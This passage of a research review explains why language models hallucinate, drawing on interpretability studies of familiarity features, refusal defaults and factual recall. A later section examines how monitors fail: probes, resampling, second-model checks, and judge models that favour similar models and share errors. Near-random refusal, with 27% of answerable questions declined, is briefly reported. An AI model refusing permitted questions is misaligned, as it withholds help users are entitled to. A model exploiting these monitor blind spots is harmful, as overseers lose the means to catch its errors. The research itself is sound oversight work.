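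This is strong evidence that the model could already distinguish the cases it got wrong, but its scope is narrow because the test prompts differed only in the number from those the researchers used to choose the heads. The method helped less with arithmetic. It raised Pythia 6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction, possibly because it had no reliable components for these tasks that the method could strengthen.

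Similar competition occurs in factual recall. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified attention heads whose output describes the task. When the prompt asks for a capital, for example, the logit lens decodes the output of some of these heads as "city" or "cities". The heads were more active in prompts that the model answered correctly. When they were too weak, an association could determine the answer instead. Asked which company produces the Bluesmobile, the car in *The Blues Brothers*, a model might give the film's title instead of "Dodge".

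Yang and colleagues corrected some of the errors by replacing these heads' output in failed prompts with a strengthened average of their output in successful ones. The average represented the task in general and did not contain the answer to any particular question, so the model must have supplied the answer itself. This is better evidence of stored knowledge than a high rank in the logit lens. Their account could also explain Yu and colleagues' extraction errors, since the later heads may choose badly because they receive too weak a signal about the task.

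The clearest case of shared machinery comes from mathematics. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters on matrix determinants and integration by parts. They looked at calculations in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In each model, the same few late MLP layers contributed most to the sign, whether it was right or wrong.

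Two of these layers in Qwen2.5 72B pushed towards a minus sign even when the model correctly wrote a plus. A layer between them pushed towards a plus, and the model made mistakes when that push was too weak. Across all the models, wrong minus signs outnumbered wrong plus signs by about two to one.

The researchers then subtracted a single direction, which represents the minus sign, from the models' internal states. In Llama 3.3 70B, this reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in held-out integration problems. It also damaged correct minus signs but left all 72 correct plus signs intact. One would expect this if correct and mistaken minus signs came from the same mechanism.

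The same intervention barely worked in Phi-4, although its sign-writing layers were just as easy to locate. Phi-4 spread the decision over about 15 layers and favoured the chosen sign by a much larger margin. Researchers may find the components that produce a tempting mistake and still be unable to correct it by changing them. A successful correction may also break right answers that depend on the same components.

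## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

Many models have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, but they often answer anyway. Whether a model declines also depends on how its developers trained it, what the prompt allows, and whether it recognises the name without knowing the requested fact.

A program that continues text will guess unless something stops it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball". The model had no information about Batkin, but sentences like this nearly always end with a sport. This is the same kind of error as placing Brenda Johnston in Portland. When the researchers asked the model the question as a user would, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure, because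 its training as an assistant had added something that can stop it from guessing.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of unfamiliarity using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's internal state $x$ from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

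Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the $a_j$ are zero, so researchers can see which kinds of text activate each feature.

The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then measured how often each feature was active at the last token of a name, and scored it by the difference:

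$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A feature that is active for 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. The researchers scored each feature on all four types of subject and chose the one with the highest minimum score, to avoid picking a feature that worked for only one type, such as obscure basketball players. They chose a feature for known names in the same way.

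In the smaller model, the known-name feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-name feature for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that sorting names this way is rough, because a model can guess a fact correctly or fail to recall one it has stored.

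The researchers tested whether the features affect behaviour by adding each one's direction to the model's state while it answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost every time, and adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often. Because these additions were about twice the size of the state, a second experiment is more informative about normal use. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction, the model declined far less often. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

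The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features changed how often the chat model declined to answer. Training the model to decline therefore seems to have used a signal already present in the base model.

The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. The attention heads that extract facts attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the feature reduced their attention even to well-known names. This could help explain why unassociated hallucinations depend so weakly on the subject.

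However, the signal has little influence on what the model reports about itself. When asked whether it was sure it knew a subject, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

### A default that familiarity switches off

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such features by mapping which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt. The map for the question about Michael Batkin's sport contains two competing paths. One leads from features for sport to the names of sports, and the other leads through a group of "can't answer" features to the apology. The second path determines the model's response.

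Much of the input to the "can't answer" features comes from features that are active whenever a user is talking to the assistant, whatever the question. The model therefore seems to lean towards declining by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens that tendency.

A familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" features that are active by default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

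The researchers tested this account by changing the activity of these features in both prompts. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the unknown-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

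### A familiar name and a missing fact

This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

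The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. The model declines if the total push to decline exceeds the support for its best answer.

| Question | Default push to decline | Effect of an unfamiliar name | Effect of a recognised name | Total push to decline | Support for best answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 8 | Answers correctly |
| Batkin's sport | 4 | +2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | Declines |
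| Batson's paper | 4 | +2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | Declines |
| Karpathy's paper | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 3 | Names a wrong paper |

In this example, the model has no better answer for Karpathy than for Batson. It answers for Karpathy only because recognising his name removes most of its tendency to decline.

The experiments on Haiku fit this account. Several of the known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer, and activating them in the Batson prompt made it invent a paper.

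If the model had no Karpathy paper stored, its mistake was both ignorant and tempting. It was ignorant because the fact was missing, and tempting because the model favored a famous paper in Karpathy's field. Familiarity with the name let the model answer, and the name's association with deep learning led it to that particular paper.

Lindsey and colleagues did not separately test whether the model had stored a correct answer, though. Karpathy co-authored a widely cited paper with a similar title, "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge". If the model had stored that fact and a more famous ImageNet paper displaced it, the mistake was tempting but not ignorant.

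Psychologists call a person's sense that they could answer a question a feeling of knowing. According to the psychologist Asher Koriat, people infer it from whatever comes to mind, without inspecting the memory itself. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, borrow the term for a model's own judgement of whether it can answer. They ask "Can you answer this question correctly?" and calculate

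$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

Here, an "illusion" means the model judges that it can answer but gets the answer wrong, and an "omission" means it judges that it can't but would have been right.

A model can learn more facts while its judgement of whether it knows an answer gets worse. When Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but in six of them this judgement became worse at predicting which answers would be right. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgement fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance.

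Fu and colleagues also found that the judgement depends most on layers about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier research placed stored facts about one-third of the way through. They take this as a sign that the judgement is separate from recall. But the model gives its judgement as a "yes" or "no" answer, and the studies of sycophancy found that models settle on answers of any kind fairly late, so the depth alone is weak evidence that the two are separate.

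*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) also distinguishes recognising a name from knowing a fact. It found a signal in Bielik, a family of Polish models, that separates famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. The signal marks unfamiliar names rather than missing facts, so it can't show when the model lacks a fact about someone famous.

Fame by itself does not cause mistakes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with a right and a wrong scientist as candidates. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. For one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as one between a scientist and an institution or award. Models also tend to know more about famous people, which may make a famous wrong candidate easier to rule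 out. A familiar name is a problem mainly when the model recognises it well but knows little about the matter in question.

### Does every model decline by default?

Later work confirms that familiarity can control whether a model declines, but it does not show that every model declines by default. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 12 models from four families on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In every family, a probe could distinguish real names from invented ones before the model began its answer.

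In the models adapted to Polish, the familiarity score also rose with the subject's popularity on Wikipedia (average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in the other models). Two of the adapted models had correlations about 0.17 higher than the models they were built from. The score therefore seems to reflect what a model was trained on, and not just whether a name looks plausible.

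Brzezinka then steered Gemma 4 12B along the direction of familiarity at a single layer. Steering toward familiarity reduced refusals about unknown subjects from 73% to 0%, and steering away from it increased refusals about well-known subjects from 24% to 100%. This extends the result from Gemma 2 to a newer and larger model. But Gemma 4 12B was the only one of the 12 models that declined to answer without any intervention. Qwen3 14B confidently answered questions about even the most obscure subjects, and only 16% of its answers about the most popular tenth of subjects were correct.

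Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that some models answer by default. The study used 784 questions, some about events after the models' training text ends and others about older but obscure facts. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all of them about recent events and nearly all naming a year. It declined none of the older questions and got 156 of them wrong. It seems to have learned to decline when a question contains a recent date, which doesn't help with an obscure fact from 1968.

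Results from a sparse autoencoder give this view some support. Kazei found features associated with declining to answer, including one that promotes the first word of "As of my knowledge cutoff", but no feature for making things up. This model seems to invent an answer through the same process it ordinarily uses to answer, but with the fact missing. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's states, so it could have missed a feature for making things up.

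Kazei places Llama 3.2 3B with the models that decline by default, because it declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. This is evidence about Llama's behaviour more than its mechanism, since the model could also have learned to respond strongly to recent dates. A probe predicted its refusals only 2.2 percentage points better than the wording of the questions did.

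When Kazei steered Qwen away from refusing on 30 questions it had refused, 77% of its responses became wrong answers and almost none became right ones. So Qwen had refused questions it could not answer correctly, which is unsurprising because they were about events after its training.

Pushing the model along the refusal direction in 30 cases where it had answered wrongly made nearly all its responses begin like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. Writing the opening words of a refusal for the model had about the same effect, so the direction mostly controls how the response begins.

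### Recognising an unanswerable question without declining it

A model can give an answer even when its internal states indicate that it lacks one. The Bielik models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes, although the models' internal states clearly marked the names as unfamiliar. Only the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, ever declined, and it did so twice. In Gemma 4 12B, the familiarity score in the middle layers barely predicted which unknown names the model would decline to discuss (an AUROC of about 0.6), while states in later layers predicted this well. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity is separate from the policy for acting on it.

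A probe can separate answerable from unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B's internal states with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but the model declines only 24% of the unanswerable ones. It declines 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals have almost no relation to this distinction. However, the probe might identify the unanswerable questions from their wording, since they ask about opinions, hypothetical cases and the future. Some of the refusals on answerable questions may also be sensible, because those questions include trivia that the model may not know.

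The same worry about wording applies to an earlier paper, *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024). Ji, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama 2 7B's internal states to tell 2020 news headlines, which the model had probably seen in training, from 2024 headlines, which it could not have seen. The classifier was right 80% of the time. They matched the two sets for length and meaning, but headlines from different years can still contain clues to their date. In Kazei's data, the text of a question was enough to tell with about 95% accuracy whether it concerned recent events.

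In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) controlled the material more tightly by using a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of cases for models that take video as well as text. The video settles the answer in one case of each pair, while in the other a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself has no answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best overall score of the 16 models on the benchmark, declined 49% of the unanswerable cases. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort declined 10%. When the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, these figures rose to 78% and 57%, and wrongly declined cases stayed below 5%. The models could often recognise that evidence was missing, but they rarely acted on this unprompted. Kim and colleagues found that giving models permission to say they don't know had a similar effect on factual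 questions.

Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. In 24% of the cases where a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL invented an answer, it first expressed doubt. On one set of badly posed questions, it declined to answer 72%, compared with 82% for the non-reasoning version.

Pramono and colleagues then trained probes on cases where Qwen3-VL 8B had invented an answer, each paired with its answerable version. These probes worked about as well as those trained on all the cases, with AUROCs of up to 0.88. They also worked when trained on one kind of missing evidence and tested on another, so they weren't just detecting a specific visual feature such as a wall. But some of these transfer scores were close to chance, and the researchers used the test data to pick the best layer for each test, which inflates the scores.

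To test whether the signal affects behaviour, the researchers added its direction to the model's states when the model was given answerable videos. The table shows the change in the share of cases where the model declined to answer.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for "I don't know" when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% |
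| LLaVA-Video 7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% |

In Qwen, the same addition had almost no effect under the ordinary prompt but a large effect when the prompt asked for refusals. Whether the model declines must therefore depend on something besides the signal. In LLaVA, the effect did not depend on the prompt, so not all models work this way.

The missing information in these cases should come from the video rather than the model's weights, so these are not ignorant mistakes in the strict sense. They are evidence that recognising that information is missing and declining to make it up can be separate steps. Training a model to abstain could strengthen the link between these steps without teaching it any new facts.

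### Invented buttons on web pages

A model can also guess when the information it needs is in its prompt. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a web agent, a model that operates websites by clicking and typing. At each step, the prompt listed every available action and told the model to choose only from the list. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax, the model tried to type into a search box that was not listed, although it could have clicked "Shop".

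The logit lens shows the model's top tokens at each layer as it writes the element's name. In invented actions, the predictions in layers 21 to 27 of 28 converge on a few generic labels, such as "Search", "Enter", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24, the top token is often the Chinese word for "search", which the English word later replaces. In valid actions, the predictions in the same layers converge on labels from the page. When it invents an action, the model seems to represent the needed step in general terms and name the element that would usually perform it.

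More knowledge of the world would not have prevented this error, because the model didn't need to remember anything about CarMax. Its general knowledge contributed to the error, since many websites do have a search box. The error resembles a tempting mistake in that a learned expectation overrode the text in the prompt. But the lens results show no sign that a valid label was ahead at first, and a page often offers several reasonable actions, so there may have been no single right answer to override. The error is better described as a guess that the model failed to check against the page.

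The list had some effect on the model's answer. When Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list with noise in cases where the model had written "Search", the probability of that word fell to 33%. It stayed at 67% when they corrupted the task description instead. They could not identify which entries in the list mattered.

They also could not find a small group of components responsible for the invented actions. Their best adjustment of attention heads and MLP layers corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Steering along the direction found by a probe worked much better, correcting up to 85% and spoiling 7%. But it lost much of its effect when they changed the list's text format, so the direction probably represents the layout of the prompt as well as whether the model is about to invent something.

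## Which of these mistakes can a monitor catch?

A monitor is any check that flags answers likely to be wrong. It can be a probe on the model's internal states, a threshold on its confidence, a second round of questions, or a check against another model or a source. Mistakes like Portland, where the model has almost no relevant information, are the easiest to catch. Probes and confidence scores often miss mistakes like Chicago, which come from a strong association. A second model can also miss a misconception that many models share.

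### Sorting errors with a probe

In a 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort answers into three groups: correct answers, errors on facts the model knew, and errors on facts it didn't. The classifier used the model's internal state at the last token of the answer. The groups were roughly equal in size, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 60–70% when the prompt began with three wrong answers and about 50% under milder prompts.

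These figures don't show which groups the classifier could tell apart. If it recognised every error on an unknown fact but guessed between the other two groups, it would still score

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} \approx 67\%,$$

and it would be useless for catching errors on known facts. The researchers' two-way tests make this extreme case unlikely, because probes also separated errors on known facts from correct answers better than chance.

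Errors on known facts are also rare, so even a fairly good probe would raise many false alarms. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 known facts wrong, and a probe flags 70% of the errors and 30% of the correct answers. The probe would flag 35 errors and 285 correct answers, so only about 11% of the answers it flagged would be errors.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested whether a probe still works when the prompt changes. They trained probes on one type of prompt, such as instructions to be truthful, and tested them on another, such as the story about Bob's exam. For Llama on TriviaQA, these probes came within 5% of the accuracy of probes trained on the target prompt. This transfer is useful for a monitor because nobody can predict how users will phrase their questions. The researchers also take it as a sign that the errors have the same mechanism under every prompt, but that is less certain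 because a probe that only detected low confidence could transfer just as well.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) sorted errors by the pattern of the model's responses when it answered the same TriviaQA question 30 times. It then trained a probe to recognise each pattern from the model's internal states during a single answer. The table gives the range of the probe's AUROC across four Mistral and Llama models.

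| Pattern over 30 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Right answer in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| The same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |

A model that gives more than ten different answers to the same question is probably guessing, as in an ignorant mistake. One that keeps giving the same wrong answer may have a misconception or a strong association. These patterns correspond only roughly to the two kinds of mistake, because Orgad and colleagues did not separately test whether the model had stored each fact. But the results suggest that scattered guesses are much easier to recognise from the model's internal activations than a wrong answer it gives consistently.

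Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe detects errors best when it reads the model's internal states at the answer itself, such as at "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For one Mistral model on TriviaQA, reading at the answer instead of at the end of the response raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.71 to 0.85.

These probes didn't transfer well between different kinds of task. A probe trained on factual questions worked on other factual questions, but on tasks such as sentiment analysis it was rarely better than a score computed from the output logits. This is compatible with *HACK*, which changed the prompt but not the task.

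### Why strong associations escape detection

Cheang and colleagues tested detectors separately on associated and unassociated hallucinations. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested it on 200 of each. They also tried two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the number of Wikipedia page views for the person in the question. The table shows the AUROCs.

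| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the final token's state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

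Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. Answer probability was no better than guessing at detecting associated errors, so a confidence threshold would not catch them. Part of this gap may come from the labelling method, which tends to put confident errors in the associated group.

Page views, shown in the last row, contain no information about the model's answer, yet they identified unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. A probe could therefore get most of its score by detecting whether the person is famous. That would also explain why the probes fail on associated errors, which mostly concern famous people.

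A monitor in use will face both kinds of error. When Cheang and colleagues added the harder-to-catch errors to the training data for their Llama probes, the AUROC for the easier kind, unassociated errors, fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues controlled for the subject's fame by using a probe to choose the best of 30 answers to the same question. When the model mostly gave one wrong answer but occasionally the right one, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The internal states therefore contain some information about which answer is right, even when the model gives a wrong one much more often. A monitor with access to only one answer can't make this comparison.

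### Fourteen methods, sorted by a rewording test

Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using their own two labels. They call a hallucination a semantic illusion if some rewording gets the right answer, and a confabulation if no rewording does and the model never expresses doubt. The next table gives averages for the seven methods that use a measure of uncertainty.

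| Type of error | Missed, answer-only prompts | Missed, "I don't know" allowed | Corrected, answer-only prompts | Corrected, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 50.4% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The difference in correction is large and fits the definitions, since a model that can already produce the right answer is more likely to be able to fix its error. The difference in detection is less clear. With answer-only prompts, the methods missed both kinds of mistake about equally often. Miss rates also varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points.

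A miss rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every answer would miss no mistakes and still be useless. These figures therefore can't be compared with Cheang and colleagues' AUROCs, which account for false alarms.

The best signal depended on the type of error. The two methods that use doubt expressed in the output were best at catching expressed uncertainty and worst at catching confabulations. The four methods that use internal states caught confabulations better than they caught semantic illusions. The three methods that compare several answers were the best of the three groups at correcting semantic illusions. These groups are small, and some methods belong to more than one.

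### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Kim and colleagues call confabulations a blind spot and link them to missing or inaccessible knowledge. Cheang and colleagues found that errors without a strong association, the kind closest to ignorant mistakes, are easier to detect. Taken at face value, the two studies disagree about whether ignorant mistakes are hard to detect.

Most of the conflict between the studies comes from their different definitions. The table shows how each study would label three errors if the model were allowed to say "I don't know".

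| Error | Cheang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, with doubt under some wordings | Unassociated | Expressed uncertainty |
| "Chicago" for Obama, but "Honolulu" under some wording | Associated | Semantic illusion |
| "Chicago" for Obama under every wording, never with doubt | Associated | Confabulation |

Once the prompt allowed it, expressions of uncertainty replaced most confabulations, probably including many errors like Portland. Many of the few remaining confabulations may come from strong associations or firm misconceptions, which Cheang and colleagues would also expect detectors to miss.

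With answer-only prompts, the confabulation group still contains the errors that the model would express doubt about if the prompt allowed it. This may be why internal signals detect confabulations well, which would be consistent with Cheang and colleagues' results. To confirm this, researchers would have to label the same errors both ways and run the same detectors on them.

### Does a probe detect truth or the model's own opinion?

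A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones may instead learn to detect something that usually accompanies right answers, such as the model's own judgement that its answer is right. Lu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, using cases where the model misjudged its answer.

Lu gave four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters mathematics problems and questions about film actors, and sampled eight answers per question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu kept one of each and asked the model whether each was correct. Lu counted only confident verdicts. In Lu's example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 (it is 196), then gives "Yes" a probability of 86% when asked whether that is correct.

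Comparing a probe's scores on wrong answers that the model endorses and right answers that it rejects can show whether the probe detects truth or the model's verdict. If it detects truth, it should score the rejected right answers higher, and if it detects the verdict, it should score the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu trained probes on right and wrong answers in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probes scored the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for ranking the wrong answer above the right one.

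Lu then tried to separate truth from verdict. If $\mu$ is the average internal state for each combination of correctness and verdict, the two directions are

$$W_{\text{verdict}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{\text{right, yes}} - \mu_{\text{right, no}}) + (\mu_{\text{wrong, yes}} - \mu_{\text{wrong, no}})\big],$$

$$W_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{\text{right, yes}} - \mu_{\text{wrong, yes}}) + (\mu_{\text{right, no}} - \mu_{\text{wrong, no}})\big].$$

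The verdict direction compares endorsed and rejected answers that are equally correct, and the truth direction compares right and wrong answers that received the same verdict. When Lu tested them on the other subject, the verdict direction predicted verdicts with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The truth direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The pattern was similar on TruthfulQA and MMLU.

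The model's verdict matches the truth on most ordinary answers, so a probe that follows the verdict can still catch many errors. Lu chose cases where the two disagree and did not estimate how common they are. The study also tested only simple directions computed from averages, and a more complex probe might do better. But a probe that follows the verdict misses the errors the model would confidently defend, and a user is also least likely to catch those by asking "are you sure?"

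When a probe disagrees with a model's answer, the disagreement is weak evidence that the model has stored the right answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old models. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets, by margins from under 1 to more than 20 percentage points. In many cases, however, this was because the probes were better calibrated on uncertain questions, and confident contradictions between probe and answer were rare on two of the datasets.

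Liu and colleagues also found that probes and answers did well on partly different questions. Averaging the two raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions to 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the model's answers alone. A monitor may therefore do better by combining internal states with output confidence than by using either alone.

### Asking again

Repeated sampling catches answers that vary. If a model gives ten different birthplaces for Brenda Johnston, the disagreement is a clear warning, and the monitor can detect it without access to the model's internal states. Repeated sampling is weak against errors the model repeats. Cheang and colleagues report that consistency checks also struggled to separate associated errors from correct answers.

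Rewording a question can expose errors that repeating it would miss. If each paraphrase has a 15% chance of getting the right answer, about typical for Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions, and the responses are independent, ten paraphrases will produce at least one right answer with probability $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$. Real responses are correlated, so the true figure is probably lower. Rewording is better for detecting errors than for correcting them, because most answers would still be wrong and a majority vote would choose a wrong one.

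Rewording a prompt that contains a distractor only helps if it removes the distractor. When a user asks for the capital of France and adds "I'm fairly sure it's Lyon", a monitor can ask again without that sentence. Chen and colleagues studied only sycophantic errors on questions the model answered correctly without the user's opinion, so this check would have exposed all of them. It would expose a smaller share in ordinary use, where the model doesn't always know the answer. The check is also harder to apply to a long document, because the monitor may not know which passage to remove.

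### Asking a second model

Another model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared the errors of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, in pairs, on facts that both models knew. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of errors both models made by the number that at least one of them made, was only 0.09 to 0.16.

The denominator was presumably all the questions that at least one model got wrong. The paper describes it as all the questions that both models knew, including those they answered correctly, but that can't be right, because the index could then be no higher than the lower of the two models' error rates, which was at most about 0.12.

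On that reading, the index can be converted into the chance that a second model fails too. If two models make equally many errors and their Jaccard index is $J$, the share of one model's errors that the other also makes is

$$\frac{2J}{1+J},$$

or 17–28% for these values. A second model would therefore have answered correctly in roughly three-quarters of the cases or more. This overlap is small, but it is still higher than chance. If each model made errors on a random 10% of the facts, only 10% of one model's errors would also be errors for the other.

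The overlap was larger in the researchers' 2024 paper, where the index ranged from 0.1 to 0.36. This is probably because that paper included the prompt with three wrong answers. An index of 0.36 means the second model shares about 53% of the errors. Two models are less useful as checks on each other if both see the same misleading prompt.

A second model helps less with ignorant mistakes, because models of similar size can recall many of the same facts. On TriviaQA, each model could recall about 66% of the answers, and the Jaccard index for the facts that two models could recall was about 0.82. A second model would therefore recall only about 19% of the facts that the first could not reliably recall. That share falls to about 10% on Natural Questions, where each model could recall about 32% of the answers and the index was about 0.64. The second model could still reveal some of the errors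 by guessing a different answer.

### When models share a misconception

The low overlap in *HACK* doesn't apply to popular misconceptions. If a model always says that a broken mirror brings bad luck, it fails the six-answer test of knowledge, so *HACK* excludes the question from the comparison. The study therefore leaves out many of the errors that models are most likely to share.

Studies that include all errors find much more agreement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even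 when the more accurate models had different developers and architectures.

Some of this agreement is not evidence of a shared misconception. Test writers make some wrong options more plausible than others, so models would agree more often than chance even if their errors had little else in common. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, especially among accurate models, which would give the same right answer and have it marked wrong. The same caution applies to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

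Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity affects a model that judges another's answers. They measured similarity as

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models would agree if each picked options according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. If the models agree 70% of the time and the expected figure is 50%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.4.

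Nine judge models then decided whether other models' written answers were correct, without seeing a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%.

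### Would a different family of models help?

These results suggest choosing a checker from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that this has little benefit. They had 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims were true. They then counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

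$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Making both models modestly more accurate can reduce their shared errors more than making their errors modestly less correlated. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.28. They will both accept 8.5% of the false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.18 reduces this to 6.9%. Keeping the correlation at 0.28 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 5.8%.

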